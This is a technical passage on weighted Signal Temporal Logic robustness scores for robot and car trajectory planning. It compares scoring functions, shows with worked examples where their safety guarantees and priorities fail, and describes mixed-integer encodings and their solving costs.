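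Weights also break the tie when the car must either enter a blocked stretch or leave its lane. Mehdipour and colleagues calculate that the violated requirement scores −2/8 on either trajectory, so the two tie under equal weights. If avoiding the blocked stretch has weight 2 and the other two requirements have weight 1, entering it scores −0.125 and leaving the lane scores higher, at −0.0625.

The corridor example from the previous section has weights of 4 for the pedestrian and 2 for the kerb. With 1 metre of spare room, the best division under this score gives the pedestrian 2/3 of a metre, the same as under the normalised-weight score. The two scores differ when the passage is 1 metre too narrow. The normalised-weight score splits the violation, with 1/3 of a metre on the pedestrian's side. The weighted average score is a plain sum in this case, so the best choice puts the whole violation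 on the kerb's side and leaves the pedestrian's margin at zero.

When all parts of an "and" hold, each part's weight w̄ has a clear meaning, because increasing that part's margin by 1 percent raises the score by about w̄ percent. Changing metres to centimetres multiplies the scores of all satisfying trajectories by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change. This advantage over the min-max scores disappears once a part fails, because the score then adds metres to km/h.

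The weighted average score is continuous but not smooth. If two parts have equal weight and one is fixed at 1, the score is the square root of the other part's margin when that margin is positive. The slope grows without limit as the margin falls to zero, but is 1/2 when the margin is negative. The unweighted version from 2019 is discontinuous. It adds 1 to each part before taking the geometric mean and subtracts 1 afterwards, so if one part is 3, the score is about 1 when the other is just above 0, but drops to 0 when the other is exactly 0.

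In *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) compared planning with the 2019 version to planning with their own smooth score. The average min-max score was −5.467 with the 2019 version and 0.174 with theirs. The gap may be a different size for the weighted score, because they used different software for the two methods and the 2020 formula no longer has the jump.

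### Early arrival and long stays

Mehdipour and colleagues test weights on time steps by applying "eventually[0,3] (S ≥ 0)" to three signals. Each step's weight is the previous step's weight multiplied by a discount factor γ, so a smaller γ favours early success more strongly.

| Signal | Min-max score | Unweighted average score | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄ | 1 | 0.375 | 0.330 | 0.133 | 0.005 |
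| S₅ | 1 | 0.375 | 0.420 | 0.666 | 0.945 |
| S₆ | 1 | 0.375 | 0.367 | 0.300 | 0.090 |

These scores are consistent with signals that have two positive margins, 1 and 0.5, at different steps. S₅ has 1 at step 0 and 0.5 at step 1, S₆ has 1 at step 1 and 0.5 at step 3, and S₄ has 0.5 at step 2 and 1 at step 3. For γ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which sum to 1.875, so S₅ scores (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5)/1.875 = 0.667.

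The time weights alone separate these signals, and the normalised-weight min-max score would too. Averaging also gives repeated success a higher score. Under "eventually[0,5] (S > 0)" with weights from 6 down to 1, the signal 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 scores 5/21 = 0.24 and the signal 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 scores 12/21 = 0.57, whereas a weighted maximum gives both the same score.

This preference for repeated success can override the preference for early success. The signal 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 scores 6/21 = 0.29, more than the signal that succeeds once at step 1. In *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics*, Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues (2019) discuss a related score that adds up margins over time. They consider it an advantage that the system stays in the desired states longer under this score. Varnai and Dimarogonas object that the designer may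 not want this. "Eventually" requires only one visit, so a delivery robot that lingers at each stop satisfies the formula no better than one that moves on.

Strong discounting brings locality back. At γ = 0.1, step 0 has 90 percent of the weight and step 3 has 0.09 percent. If the robot cannot reach its dock before step 3, reaching it at step 3 barely raises the score.

### Soft minimum and maximum

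Another way to get useful gradients is to keep the min-max structure and replace each minimum and maximum with a smooth function. The usual soft minimum is

softmin(r) = −(1/k) · ln( e^(−k·r₁) + … + e^(−k·r_N) ).

There are two common choices for the maximum:

- the log-sum-exp maximum, (1/k) · ln( e^(k·r₁) + … + e^(k·r_N) );
- the averaging maximum, ( r₁·e^(k·r₁) + … + r_N·e^(k·r_N) ) / ( e^(k·r₁) + … + e^(k·r_N) ).

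As the positive sharpness parameter k grows, all three functions approach the exact minimum or maximum. The soft minimum lies below the exact minimum by at most ln(N)/k, and the log-sum-exp maximum lies above the exact maximum by at most the same amount. Both errors are largest when all parts are equal.

A large k makes the score accurate but brings back the weak gradients. For an "and" whose parts score 0.1 and 0.5, the larger part receives 40 percent of the gradient at k = 1 and about 0.005 percent at k = 25. A planner could start with a small k and raise it during the optimisation, but Uzun and colleagues warn that changing k this way adds decision variables and may break the algorithm's convergence guarantees.

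The approximation error can also change the sign of the score. Suppose a robot stops 0.2 metres short of its docking zone and stays there for all ten time steps covered by an "eventually" operator. With k = 10, the log-sum-exp maximum is −0.2 + ln(10)/10 ≈ 0.03, so the score is positive even though the robot never docks.

Gilpin and colleagues avoid this by combining the soft minimum with the averaging maximum. A weighted average of the parts cannot exceed the largest part, so the robot above scores −0.2. Neither function exceeds the exact value, so a positive score guarantees satisfaction, but a satisfied specification can still score negative. The robot that docked with a margin of 0.3 at step 5, after margins of −5.5, −4.1, −2.8, −1.5 and −0.4, gets −0.20 from the averaging maximum at k = 1 and 0.299 at k = 10. With the soft minimum, an "and" of two parts that both hold by 0.05 scores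 −0.019 even at k = 10.

This guarantee holds only if every "not" applies directly to a predicate, because negation turns a lower bound into an upper bound. An engineer must therefore first rewrite "not (φ and ψ)" as "not φ or not ψ". Deriving "or" from "and" by flipping signs works for the weighted average score but not here, because it turns the soft minimum, a lower bound, into the log-sum-exp maximum, an upper bound.

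Mehdipour and colleagues use a weighted form of Gilpin's score in their planning example. They multiply each part's score r by its normalised-weight factor, with tanh(βr) replacing the sign of r, and then apply the soft functions. The factors stay positive, so a positive score still implies satisfaction. But two equally weighted parts with scores of 0.05 are reduced to 0.025 each, and their soft minimum at a sharpness of 10 is −0.044. This violates the paper's condition that the overall score have the same sign as the smallest part.

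The averaging maximum can also fall when a part improves. At k = 1, it is 0.090 for the parts 0.3 and −2, but falls to 0.022 if the −2 rises to −1. An optimiser may therefore push a failing alternative further from success.

### What a sound score can combine

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no function for "and" can be sound, smooth and idempotent at once. Suppose one part is 0 and the other is positive. Soundness means the score changes sign when the first part does, so by continuity the score is 0. This is true however small the positive part is, and also with the parts swapped, so the function's slope with respect to each part is zero where both are 0. If the function is smooth, two parts with the same small positive value ε must then score much less than ε, but idempotence requires a score of exactly ε.

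Varnai and Dimarogonas give up smoothness where several parts tie for the smallest margin. When all parts are satisfied, their score is a weighted average of the margins, and each part's weight falls exponentially with its distance from the minimum divided by the minimum. With their decay rate of 3, margins of 1 and 1.2 give a score of 1.07, while margins of 1 and 10 give almost exactly 1. Small improvements to the other parts therefore raise the score and very large ones have almost no effect, but the score sometimes drops when a margin grows.

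Uzun and colleagues define a function for "and" that is not idempotent. It takes a weighted geometric mean of the squared positive parts and a weighted power mean of the squared negative parts, with a small constant ε added inside each mean. The score is the square root of the first mean minus the square root of the second. If any part is zero or negative, the geometric mean falls to ε and the score cannot be positive. If all parts are positive, the power mean is ε and the score is positive. The sign is therefore correct in both cases, but the score is very flat near zero. With ε = 0.01 and equal weights, two parts of 1 give a score of 0.90, while two parts of 0.05 give only 0.0015.

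*Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) returns to a score that responds to only some of the parts. Its sparsemax functions are smooth lower bounds on the minimum and maximum, and they give every part beyond a threshold a gradient of exactly zero. Because a solver can skip these zeros, the paper's planning runs were up to 27 times faster than with a sound log-sum-exp score.

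| Score | Positive implies satisfied | Negative implies violated | Smooth | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, unweighted | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Soft minimum with log-sum-exp maximum | no | no | yes | no |
| Gilpin and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no |
| Weighted average | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | yes | yes | except at ties | yes |
| Uzun and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |
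| Damera and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no |

### Near misses

Soundness concerns only the sign of the score. When trajectories satisfy the formula, an averaging score lets wide margins at some moments offset a near miss at another. Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 metres from a person at five time steps. On trajectory A, its distances are 7, 7, 2.05, 7 and 7 metres, so its margins are 5, 5, 0.05, 5 and 5. On trajectory B, it stays 3 metres away throughout, so its margin is 1 at every step.

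The minimum is 0.05 for A and 1 for B. With equal weights, the weighted average score is (5 × 5 × 0.05 × 5 × 5)^(1/5) = 1.99 for A and 1 for B, so an optimiser selects A. A distance error of 10 centimetres at the third step could turn A into a violation, while B would remain safe with errors of almost a metre. A would score higher than B even if its margin at the third step were only 2 millimetres.

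Time weights are a poor remedy. The third step would need about 35 percent of the total weight to put B ahead, and at most two steps can have that much, so a designer would have to know in advance when the robot will pass the person.

*Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2025) proposes a family of scores based on generalised means. For positive margins, the generalised mean of order p is (w̄₁·r₁^p + … + w̄_N·r_N^p)^(1/p). It approaches the geometric mean as p goes to 0 and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. A lower order puts more emphasis on the smallest margin.

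| Order p | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 4.01 | 1 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 1.99 | 1 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.24 | 1 |
| minus infinity (minimum) | 0.05 | 1 |

The generalised mean of positive margins is positive at every order, but individual margins can be smaller than the mean. At order −1 with five equal weights, a mean of s guarantees only that every margin is at least s/5. At order 0, the mean gives no positive lower bound on individual margins, because a large enough margin can offset another positive margin, however small.

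Averaging can also give a brief, serious violation a better score than a longer, milder one. If the robot passes the person at 1 metre for one of the five steps and keeps its distance otherwise, it scores −0.2. If it passes at 1.7 metres for four steps, it scores −0.24. The optimiser therefore selects the single close pass, although its score under the minimum is much worse, at −1 against −0.3.

A planner can use an average in its objective and still rule out near misses by separately constraining the minimum, for example by requiring every distance margin to be at least 0.5 metres. The sparsemax score can express this constraint smoothly. It never exceeds the exact score, so a sparsemax score of at least 0.5 guarantees an exact margin of at least 0.5 metres.

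## What weights can and cannot guarantee about safety

The soundness of weighted STL guarantees that a trajectory that violates the formula never ranks above one that satisfies it with some margin, whatever positive weights are chosen.

A careless designer might give the robot's requirement to keep 2 metres from a person a weight of 1 and its requirement to reach the dock a weight of 1,000. One trajectory meets both requirements with a centimetre to spare. Another passes the person a centimetre too close but docks with a margin of 5 metres. Under the normalised-weight score, the first gets 0.00001 and the second −0.00001, so the compliant trajectory still ranks higher.

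The satisfying trajectory scores only slightly higher than the violating one, and planners rarely maximise the score alone. In their planning example, Mehdipour and colleagues subtract 0.05 · J from the score, where J is half the sum of the squared control inputs. Under this objective, the planner would prefer the violating trajectory if its J were just 0.0004 lower. A planner that also penalises control effort therefore still needs the hard constraint that the score be positive.

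The guarantee also depends on a positive score meaning that the specification holds and a negative score meaning that it fails. Gilpin and colleagues' smooth score meets only the first condition. At a sharpness of 10, a trajectory that satisfies two requirements by 0.05 each scores −0.019, while one that violates the first by 0.01 and satisfies the second by 5 scores −0.010. The violating trajectory ranks higher even without weights, so a planner that picks the highest available score may choose it unless the planner accepts only positive scores.

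### When every option breaks a rule

If no trajectory satisfies the formula, the weights determine which violating trajectory the planner chooses. The same happens if satisfying trajectories exist but the optimiser finds none. A gradient method that stops at a negative score cannot distinguish these cases, whereas an exact solver can prove that no satisfying trajectory exists. Weighted STL therefore acts as a soft constraint only when the designer accepts trajectories with negative scores.

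On the two-lane road, the car can reach the green area only by entering the blocked stretch or leaving its lane. With a weight of 2 on avoiding the blocked stretch and 1 on each of the other requirements, the weighted average score is −0.125 for entering the stretch and −0.0625 for leaving the lane, so the car leaves its lane. If the designer instead puts the weight of 2 on staying in the lane, the scores swap and the car enters the blocked stretch.

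A weight of 2 on avoiding the blocked stretch keeps the car out of it only while the total lane violation is less than twice the total violation from driving through. Suppose a longer blockage kept the car out of its lane for more steps, so that the lane margins added up to −5 over the eight time steps instead of −2, while the margins for a shortcut through the blockage still added up to −2. With the same weights, leaving the lane would score −0.156 and the shortcut −0.125, so the planner would send the car through the blocked stretch. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the blockage is a row of cones or a road crew, which the formula does not specify.

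Mehdipour and colleagues compare two trajectories, but a real car could also stop. A car that waits in its lane violates only the goal requirement. If it stops 3 units short of the green area, it is at least 3 units away at every step, so the "eventually" part scores −3 or less and the whole formula scores −0.75 or less, far worse than either trajectory. Stopping would score better than leaving the lane only if the goal's weight were less than one twelfth of the lane's. Few designers would choose a goal weight that low, since reaching the destination seems to matter more than that. But a missed goal is measured by the distance still to go, which is usually much larger than the depth of a safety violation, so nearly equal weights favour the goal.

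### Two regions at once

In 2023, Cardona, Kamale and Vasile tested weights on a robot given the impossible task of being in two separate regions at the same time. They used weight ratios of 1:1 and 20:1, and warned that the robot satisfies neither demand if the weights differ only slightly.

Even a large difference in weights seems to leave the preferred requirement slightly violated. Let the regions be 11 units apart, and let v₁ and v₂ be the robot's distances from the preferred region and the other region. On the line between them, v₁ + v₂ = 11. Both min-max scores are highest when the weighted violations are equal. With weights of 20:1, this means 20 · v₁ = v₂, so v₁ = 11/21, or about 0.52 units.

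| Weight ratio | Distance from preferred region | Distance from other region |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 2:1 | 3.67 | 7.33 |
| 20:1 | 0.52 | 10.48 |
| 100:1 | 0.11 | 10.89 |
| 1,000:1 | 0.01 | 10.99 |

No finite ratio brings the distance to zero. If the preferred requirement is to stay out of a danger zone, the robot is still 0.52 units inside the zone at 20:1. A designer could tighten that requirement by 0.6 units before planning. The conflict would then be 11.6 units wide, and the robot would violate the tightened requirement by 0.55 units. Because this is less than the 0.6-unit buffer, the robot would stay outside the actual danger zone. This works only if the designer knows in advance how severe the conflict can become. The same buffer would be too small for a conflict of 20 units.

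This outcome comes from using the minimum, not from weighting itself. As in the narrow corridor, the weighted average score puts the whole violation on the requirement with the smaller weight, even if the weights differ only slightly. The robot then stops at the edge of the preferred region with zero margin, so the smallest disturbance could push it out.

### A hard bound on the score

In their weighted planning problem, Mehdipour and colleagues keep the hard constraint that the score must be at least ε, where ε is zero or more. The weights then affect only which trajectory is selected from those that satisfy every requirement.

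A weighted score does not translate directly into a safety margin. *Formal Methods for Multi-Robot Systems* (Cardona Calderon, 2025) gives the example of a signal with the value 1 that must stay between 0 and 5. Its plain STL score is 1, and a disturbance of up to 1 cannot change the verdict. If the lower limit has weight 2 and the upper limit weight 1, multiplying the margins by the weights gives a score of 2, but the signal still tolerates a disturbance of only 1. For a satisfied formula with multiplied weights, dividing the score by the largest combined weight in the formula gives a disturbance the signal can safely withstand. This relies on the inequality that the weighted score is at most the largest combined weight times the plain score. Cardona Calderon states it for all signals, but it can fail for violated formulas. If a part with weight 1 fails by 1 and a part with weight 2 holds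 comfortably, the weighted score is −1, which is above the inequality's limit of 2 × −1 = −2.

The same bound can therefore demand quite different distances. For a pedestrian requirement with weight 4 and a kerb requirement with weight 2, a bound of 0.1 has these effects:

| Score | Smallest margin to pedestrian | Smallest margin to kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised weights | 0.30 m | 0.15 m |
| Multiplied weights | 0.025 m | 0.05 m |

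A positive bound on the weighted average score does not guarantee any particular margin on either requirement, because the score can meet the bound even when one requirement is barely satisfied.

Under a hard bound, a minor requirement such as staying in the lane can prevent the planner from finding any trajectory. On the two-lane road, the bound rules out entering the blocked stretch, leaving the lane and stopping, so the planner returns no trajectory, even though a car moving at speed still needs a command.

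### Hard safety with weighted preferences

A designer can avoid this by splitting the specification. The safety requirements go into a plain STL formula, and the planner accepts only trajectories whose unweighted score on that formula is at least some margin m. The remaining requirements go into a wSTL formula whose score the planner maximises and which may be negative:

maximise r(preferences) − λJ subject to ρ(safety) ≥ m.

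Here r is the weighted score and ρ is the plain STL score. The safety formula is unweighted, so m keeps its meaning. If all safety predicates are distances in metres and m is 0.5, every accepted trajectory stays safe as long as each distance is off by less than half a metre. The cost term cannot make an unsafe trajectory acceptable, however large λ is.

In the road example, the designer could make avoiding the blocked stretch a safety requirement and leave the goal and the lane as preferences. The car would then leave its lane to get past. If the designer also adds a safe distance from oncoming traffic to the safety formula, the car waits whenever another car is too close, because waiting is the best option left. The designer no longer has to keep the goal's weight below a twelfth of any other weight.

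One drawback of this arrangement is that it doesn't reward safety margins beyond m, so a planner that favors speed will pass the pedestrian at exactly the minimum permitted distance. Adding the distance requirement to the preferences as well would reward extra room without weakening the constraint.

The constraint can also stop the robot altogether. A delivery robot that must keep 2 metres from everyone will not pass a person in a corridor if that leaves only 1.9 metres between them, even if everyone involved would prefer that it did. Giving the delivery goal a higher weight does not help, so the designer has to change the rule, for instance by allowing 1 metre at walking pace.

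Most seriously, the safety formula may have no solution. If a pedestrian steps out 1.5 metres in front of a robot with a 2-metre rule, the robot violates the rule at step 0, whatever it plans. The planner therefore needs a fallback. One option is to drop the preferences and maximise the safety score alone, even though it is negative. This makes the violation as small as possible without trading safety against a delivery deadline. If the safety formula has several clauses, the fallback must again select which to relax.

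### All-or-nothing operators in wSTL+

Another proposal changes the language. *Preferences on Partial Satisfaction using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* introduced wSTL+, which keeps the weighted operators and adds "exclusive" versions of them. The paper describes the exclusive operators as hard constraints that forbid partial satisfaction of chosen parts. Cardona Calderon gives their definitions:

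- Exclusive "and" requires all of its parts to hold or all of them to fail.
- Exclusive "always" requires its formula to hold at every step in the interval or at none.
- Exclusive "or" requires exactly one part to hold.
- Exclusive "eventually" requires its formula to hold at exactly one step.

"Hard" has an unusual meaning here. If two parts have scores of −1 and −2, ordinary "and" scores −2, but exclusive "and" scores 1, because the two scores have the same sign. In one of Cardona Calderon's examples, the exclusive "and" joins regions that do not overlap, and the robot visits neither. Accepting failure of both parts may be what the designer wants for a delivery that only makes sense if both packages arrive. It is wrong for safety, because a robot that stays within 2 metres of a person for the whole interval satisfies the exclusive "always" version of the 2-metre rule.

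The score for exclusive "or" can also be wrong when there are more than two parts, because it is positive whenever at least one part holds and at least one fails. Three parts with scores of 1, 1 and −1 get a positive score, although two of them hold and the definition allows only one. Similarly, exclusive "eventually" over ten steps can score positive when its formula holds at nine of them. The planner in the dissertation limits the number of satisfied parts through separate constraints, but a monitor that used only the score would give the wrong verdict in these cases.

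The planner for wSTL+ first maximises the share of the specification that the trajectory satisfies, rather than the robustness score. For "and", this share is the weighted average of the parts' shares, and for "always" it is the weighted average over time steps. A second optimisation then widens the margins of the inequalities that the chosen trajectory satisfies.

This handles the task of being in two regions at once better than the min-max scores do. Cardona Calderon asked a robot to be in two diagonally opposite square regions at the same time, with weights of 0.5 and 1, and it went to the preferred region. Four inequalities define each square, two for each coordinate. Inside the preferred square, the robot satisfies all four of its inequalities and two of the other square's, for a weighted share of 0.83. With equal weights, the share would be 0.75 in either square and also in a third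 corner of the map, where the robot satisfies three inequalities from each square but is in neither. In a related test with equal weights, the planner sent the robot to the third corner. By this calculation, even a slight difference in weights gives the preferred square the highest share.

Counting satisfied steps has two drawbacks for safety requirements. Suppose keeping clear of a person for 31 steps and staying at a dock for 6 steps have equal weight, and each is a single inequality. A step too close to the person reduces satisfaction of the first requirement by 1/31, and a missed step at the dock reduces satisfaction of the second by 1/6. The planner would therefore accept five steps too close to the person in return for one more step at the dock. The count also does not reflect how severe a violation is. At the first stage, a step at 1.99 metres counts the same as a collision, and the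 second stage includes only the inequalities that hold, so once the planner has given up a step, nothing in its objective keeps the robot from coming even closer.

A designer can still use wSTL+ for the preferences and put the safety formula in a separate constraint. The exclusive operators then prevent useless half-measures, which they do well.

### Relaxed deadlines

Some requirements serve no purpose if the planner relaxes them in space. A gripper that arrives two seconds late may still do its job, but one that stops 3 centimetres short of an object cannot grasp it. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) therefore keeps the inequalities as they are and lets the planner change the time bounds.

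The planner may lengthen the interval of an "eventually" and shorten the interval of an "always". The designer sets the largest change allowed, as a fraction of the interval's length. Each requirement gets a relaxation value from 0 to 1. The value is 0 if the planner keeps the original interval, and 1 if the planner removes the requirement because meeting it would take more than the allowed change. The value of an "and" is the average of its parts' values, and the value of an "or" is the smallest of them. If the value for the whole formula is 0, the trajectory satisfies the original formula.

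In the main test, a robot with limited acceleration had to visit region A between steps 32 and 42, stay in region C from step 47 to step 67, and visit region B between steps 77 and 87. It could not meet all three requirements, so the planner produced a plan in which the robot reached A four steps early, reached B two steps late, and stayed in C for six fewer steps. Dividing these changes by the interval lengths of 11, 11 and 21 steps gives relaxation values of 4/11, 2/11 and 6/21, which average 0.277. The solver took 39 seconds. Two planners that instead maximised time robustness, which measures how far a signal can shift in time before the verdict changes, took 633 and 1,119 seconds and relaxed the requirements more.

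Buyukkocak and Aksaray prove that if at least one requirement in an "and" is achievable by itself, the planner will satisfy the inequalities of at least one requirement within the permitted time, but the theorem does not determine which one. In another of their tests, a signal x had to stay at 5 or above from step 15 to step 25, drop to −5 or below at some point between steps 35 and 45, and return to 5 or above between steps 75 and 85. The planner deleted the "always" requirement and met the other two on time. This result is sensible if all three requirements are tasks, since the planner that maximised time robustness failed all three. But designers also use "always" to write safety rules, and a planner that treats all requirements alike may delete the rule that keeps the robot away from people.

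Shortening the period covered by an "always" rule is hardly safer than deleting the rule. If a robot must stay 2 metres from people during steps 0 to 10, and the planner shortens this to steps 3 to 10, the robot may hit someone at step 1. Setting the permitted change close to zero does not protect the rule either, because the planner can still remove it instead of meeting it in full. The method therefore suits deadlines for goals, with safety rules kept outside it as constraints that the planner cannot relax.

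### Strict priorities

A strict priority order compares trajectories on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. Rulebooks for automated vehicles work this way. They measure violations of each rule and rank the rules, though some pairs may remain unranked. Minimum-violation planning, the field from which Mehdipour and colleagues took their road example, looks for the trajectory that violates the rules least when they cannot all be satisfied. It need not use a strict order, since the versions they describe express priorities as numerical weights.

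With a strict order, no gain on a lower rule can justify violating a higher one. On the two-lane road, if avoiding the blocked stretch ranks above staying in the lane, the car will leave its lane however long the detour is. When even the top rule is unachievable, the planner picks the trajectories that violate it least, whereas a hard constraint would leave it without a trajectory.

A strict priority order needs a measure that is zero whenever a trajectory satisfies the rule. If the planner ranked trajectories by their robustness score on the top rule, two trajectories would almost never tie, so the planner would keep increasing the distance to the pedestrian and almost never consider the lower rules. Designers can avoid this by measuring only the violation, or by treating all margins above a chosen distance as equal.

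Cardona Calderon tests a version in which requirements nearer the formula's outermost operator take priority. The designer doesn't have to supply any numbers, but the method cannot rank two requirements at the same level. When a robot had to be in two regions at once, the planner chose the region that appeared first in the formula, which might not be the one the designer preferred.

The dissertation enforces the order either by solving a series of optimisation problems, one for each level, or by solving a single problem in which each level counts P times as much as the next one down. P must be larger than the time horizon multiplied by the length of the formula, so with a horizon of 30 steps and a formula of 20 operators and predicates, it must be over 600. A requirement five levels down then counts for about 10⁻¹⁴ as much as one at the top, which is too small for a solver to resolve reliably.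 Cardona Calderon warns that P needs careful adjustment for this reason.

Enforcing a strict order can also reduce how much of the specification a system satisfies. In one test, a team of farm robots had more monitoring tasks than it could complete. Solving level by level satisfied 92.9 percent of the specification, compared with 97.2 percent when the solver maximised the total share satisfied. The difference is a real loss only if the order reflects how someone happened to write the formula rather than what the farmer cares about.

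### The case for trading violations

The best argument for numerical weights is that the size of a violation often matters more than its category. Under a strict order, a car would drive a kilometre on the wrong side of the road to avoid entering a coned-off area by 1 centimetre, which few people would call safer. Weights let the planner accept the 1-centimetre violation instead. Strict orders can also react sharply to noise, because a sensor reading that moves a top-level violation from 0 to 1 centimetre can change the entire manoeuvre. Mehdipour and colleagues report that weights add no computation time compared with optimising the unweighted score.

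A weight penalises every metre of violation equally, but harm rarely grows so evenly. Moving from 2 metres to 1.5 metres from a pedestrian may cause discomfort, while moving from 0.5 metres to 0 is a collision. A weight high enough to prevent the collision makes the planner far too cautious at 1.9 metres, and one that suits 1.9 metres is too low near the pedestrian. The designer can split the requirement into a 2-metre rule with a moderate weight and a 0.5-metre rule that no other requirement can outweigh.

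Such a split uses a few strict levels to separate kinds of harm that nobody wants to trade against each other, such as collisions and late deliveries, and uses weights to settle the trade-offs within each level. The designer has to estimate exchange rates only between similar things, such as a minute's delay at one address and a minute's delay at another. The top level should contain only rules that the robot can nearly always obey, for example by stopping, because no higher rule limits the choice among violations within that level.

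## Trajectories computed from weighted specifications

To plan a trajectory, a planner needs a model of the system, which is a rule x(t + 1) = f(x(t), u(t)) that gives the next state from the current state x and the input u. For a car, the state could be its position, heading and speed, and the input its steering and acceleration. The planner searches for the inputs u(0), …, u(T − 1) that

maximise r(φ) − λJ subject to the model, the limits on the inputs, and r(φ) ≥ ε.

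Here r(φ) is the weighted score, J is the control cost, and ε is zero or more. The planning period T must be at least as long as the formula's horizon. Mehdipour and colleagues multiply the cost by λ, as above, whereas Cardona Calderon minimises J − λr. Raising λ therefore gives a trajectory with a lower control cost in the 2020 paper and one with a wider margin in the dissertation.

### A mixed-integer encoding

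If the model, the cost function and all predicates are linear, the problem can be written as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Cardona, Kamale and Vasile published such an encoding for wSTL in 2023, and Cardona Calderon presents it again in the dissertation.

For example, a robot on a straight track starts at x = 0 and can move up to 3 metres per step. At steps 0, 1 and 2 it must stay behind a stop line at 5 metres, and in at least one of those steps it must be in a loading zone that begins at 3 metres. The formula is always[0,2] (5 − x ≥ 0) and eventually[0,2] (x − 3 ≥ 0). The stop line has weight 4 and the loading zone has weight 2, so when both requirements hold, the normalised-weight score multiplies the stop-line margin by 1/3 and the loading-zone margin by 2/3. The time steps have no weights.

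Each part of the formula has a score variable r and a variable z, which is 1 if the part counts towards satisfaction and 0 otherwise. M is a constant larger than any value the signals can take.

- **Predicate with margin m, at each step:** r ≤ m + M(1 − z) and r ≥ m − Mz. If z is 1, r cannot exceed the margin. If z is 0, the upper limit is so high that it has no effect.
- **Always:** r is at most the predicate's score at each of the three steps, and z can be 1 only if the predicate's z is 1 at every step.
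- **Eventually:** each step k has a selector q_k, which is 0 or 1. The score satisfies r ≤ r_k + M(1 − q_k), so only a selected step limits it. A step can be selected only if its z is 1, and at least one step must be selected if the "eventually" is to hold.
- **And:** r is at most 1/3 of the stop line's score and at most 2/3 of the loading zone's score. Both parts must have z = 1.
- **Whole formula:** z = 1 and r ≥ 0.

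"Or" has the same constraints as "eventually", with alternatives in place of time steps, and it multiplies each alternative's score by that alternative's factor.

The solver can now choose any of three steps at which to satisfy the "eventually". At step 0 the robot is 3 metres short of the zone, so choosing that step violates r ≥ 0. At step 1 it can just reach the edge of the zone, for a score of 0. At step 2 it can stop anywhere up to the line, and the score is highest where (5 − x)/3 equals 2(x − 3)/3, which gives x = 3.67 and a score of 0.44. Without weights the robot would stop at 4 metres, so the weights move it 33 centimetres further from the line.

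### Why alternatives are expensive

For "and" and "always", the solver maximises r while keeping it at most the score of every part, so r equals the smallest score. These constraints are linear inequalities and don't require the solver to choose between parts. Linear programs are easy to solve even with many thousands of variables.

For "or" and "eventually", r must lie below at least one of the scores, and the solver must choose which. Linear inequalities cannot express "at least one of these" without integer variables. A solver typically starts by allowing the selectors to take fractional values, then fixes them one by one to 0 or 1 and discards any branch that cannot beat the best trajectory found so far. In the worst case, it examines every combination of selector values.

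Safety rules cause much of this work, even though designers write them with "always". To stay out of a rectangle, a robot must be left of, right of, above or below it, which is an "or" with four alternatives at every step. Over 20 steps, that makes 4²⁰ combinations, about a trillion. The rule that keeps the robot 2 metres from a person has the same structure, because the region outside a circle is not linear and the planner has to use a polygon instead.

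In return, the solver finds the best trajectory that exists for the model, or proves that no trajectory satisfies the formula.

### Factors that assume satisfaction

The encoding multiplies each part of an "and" by 1 − w̄, where w̄ is the part's normalised weight, even though a violated part should have the factor w̄. This causes no error as long as the planner requires r ≥ 0, because every part that must hold then has a margin of zero or more. A failed alternative in an "or" also gets the wrong factor, but its score is negative either way, so it cannot be the maximum.

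If a designer drops the condition r ≥ 0 to handle conflicts, such as having to be in two regions at once, the constant factors reverse the preference that the weights express. Suppose the loading zone began at 6 metres, a metre beyond the stop line. The line has the larger weight, so the correct factors for violations are 2/3 for the line and 1/3 for the zone, and the best plan crosses the line by 33 centimetres. With the constant factors, 1/3 for the line and 2/3 for the zone, the robot crosses it by 67 centimetres. A planner that accepts violations therefore needs both sets of factors and an integer variable that selects between them.

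### The disjunction-centred encoding

In *STL and wSTL control synthesis*, Cardona, Kamale and Vasile (2025) shrink the program by creating new variables only where the formula offers a choice. An "and" holds only if all its parts hold, so the parts can share its variable. "Always" works the same way over time steps.

Cardona Calderon reports the reductions in variables and constraints for two small formulas. An STL formula with six predicates goes from 11 variables to 5 and from 20 constraints to 11. A wSTL formula with three predicates goes from 10 variables to 6 and from 16 constraints to 11. The wSTL variable counts omit two selectors that both encodings need, so the correct reduction is from 12 to 8. On the track example, the same rules reduce the number of variables from 21 to 11, but the number of binary variables (those restricted to 0 or 1) only from 9 to 7.

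The solving times were measured on a 20-core computer running Gurobi, a commercial solver, with 15 runs for each case. One test used random formulas with up to 200 clauses joined by "and". Times for STL grew linearly and were generally shorter than for wSTL, and the new encoding was faster than the old one for both languages. Weights add solving time here because an unweighted formula can use a single score variable throughout, while a weighted formula needs a new one wherever a factor rescales the score. Mehdipour and colleagues' finding that weights add no computation time applies to gradient methods.

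Another test used the same formula and increased its horizon up to 400 steps. The formula keeps six quantities within fixed limits, which takes 12 inequalities per step. At the longest horizon, an encoding with a binary variable for each inequality at each step needs 4,800 binary variables, while the new encoding needs one. But the formula contains only "and" and "always", so the problem was already easy. A rule to stay out of a rectangle takes eight binary variables per step in either wSTL encoding, four for the sides and four selectors. For such a rule, the new encoding saves some continuous variables but none of the binary variables that make the problem slow to solve.

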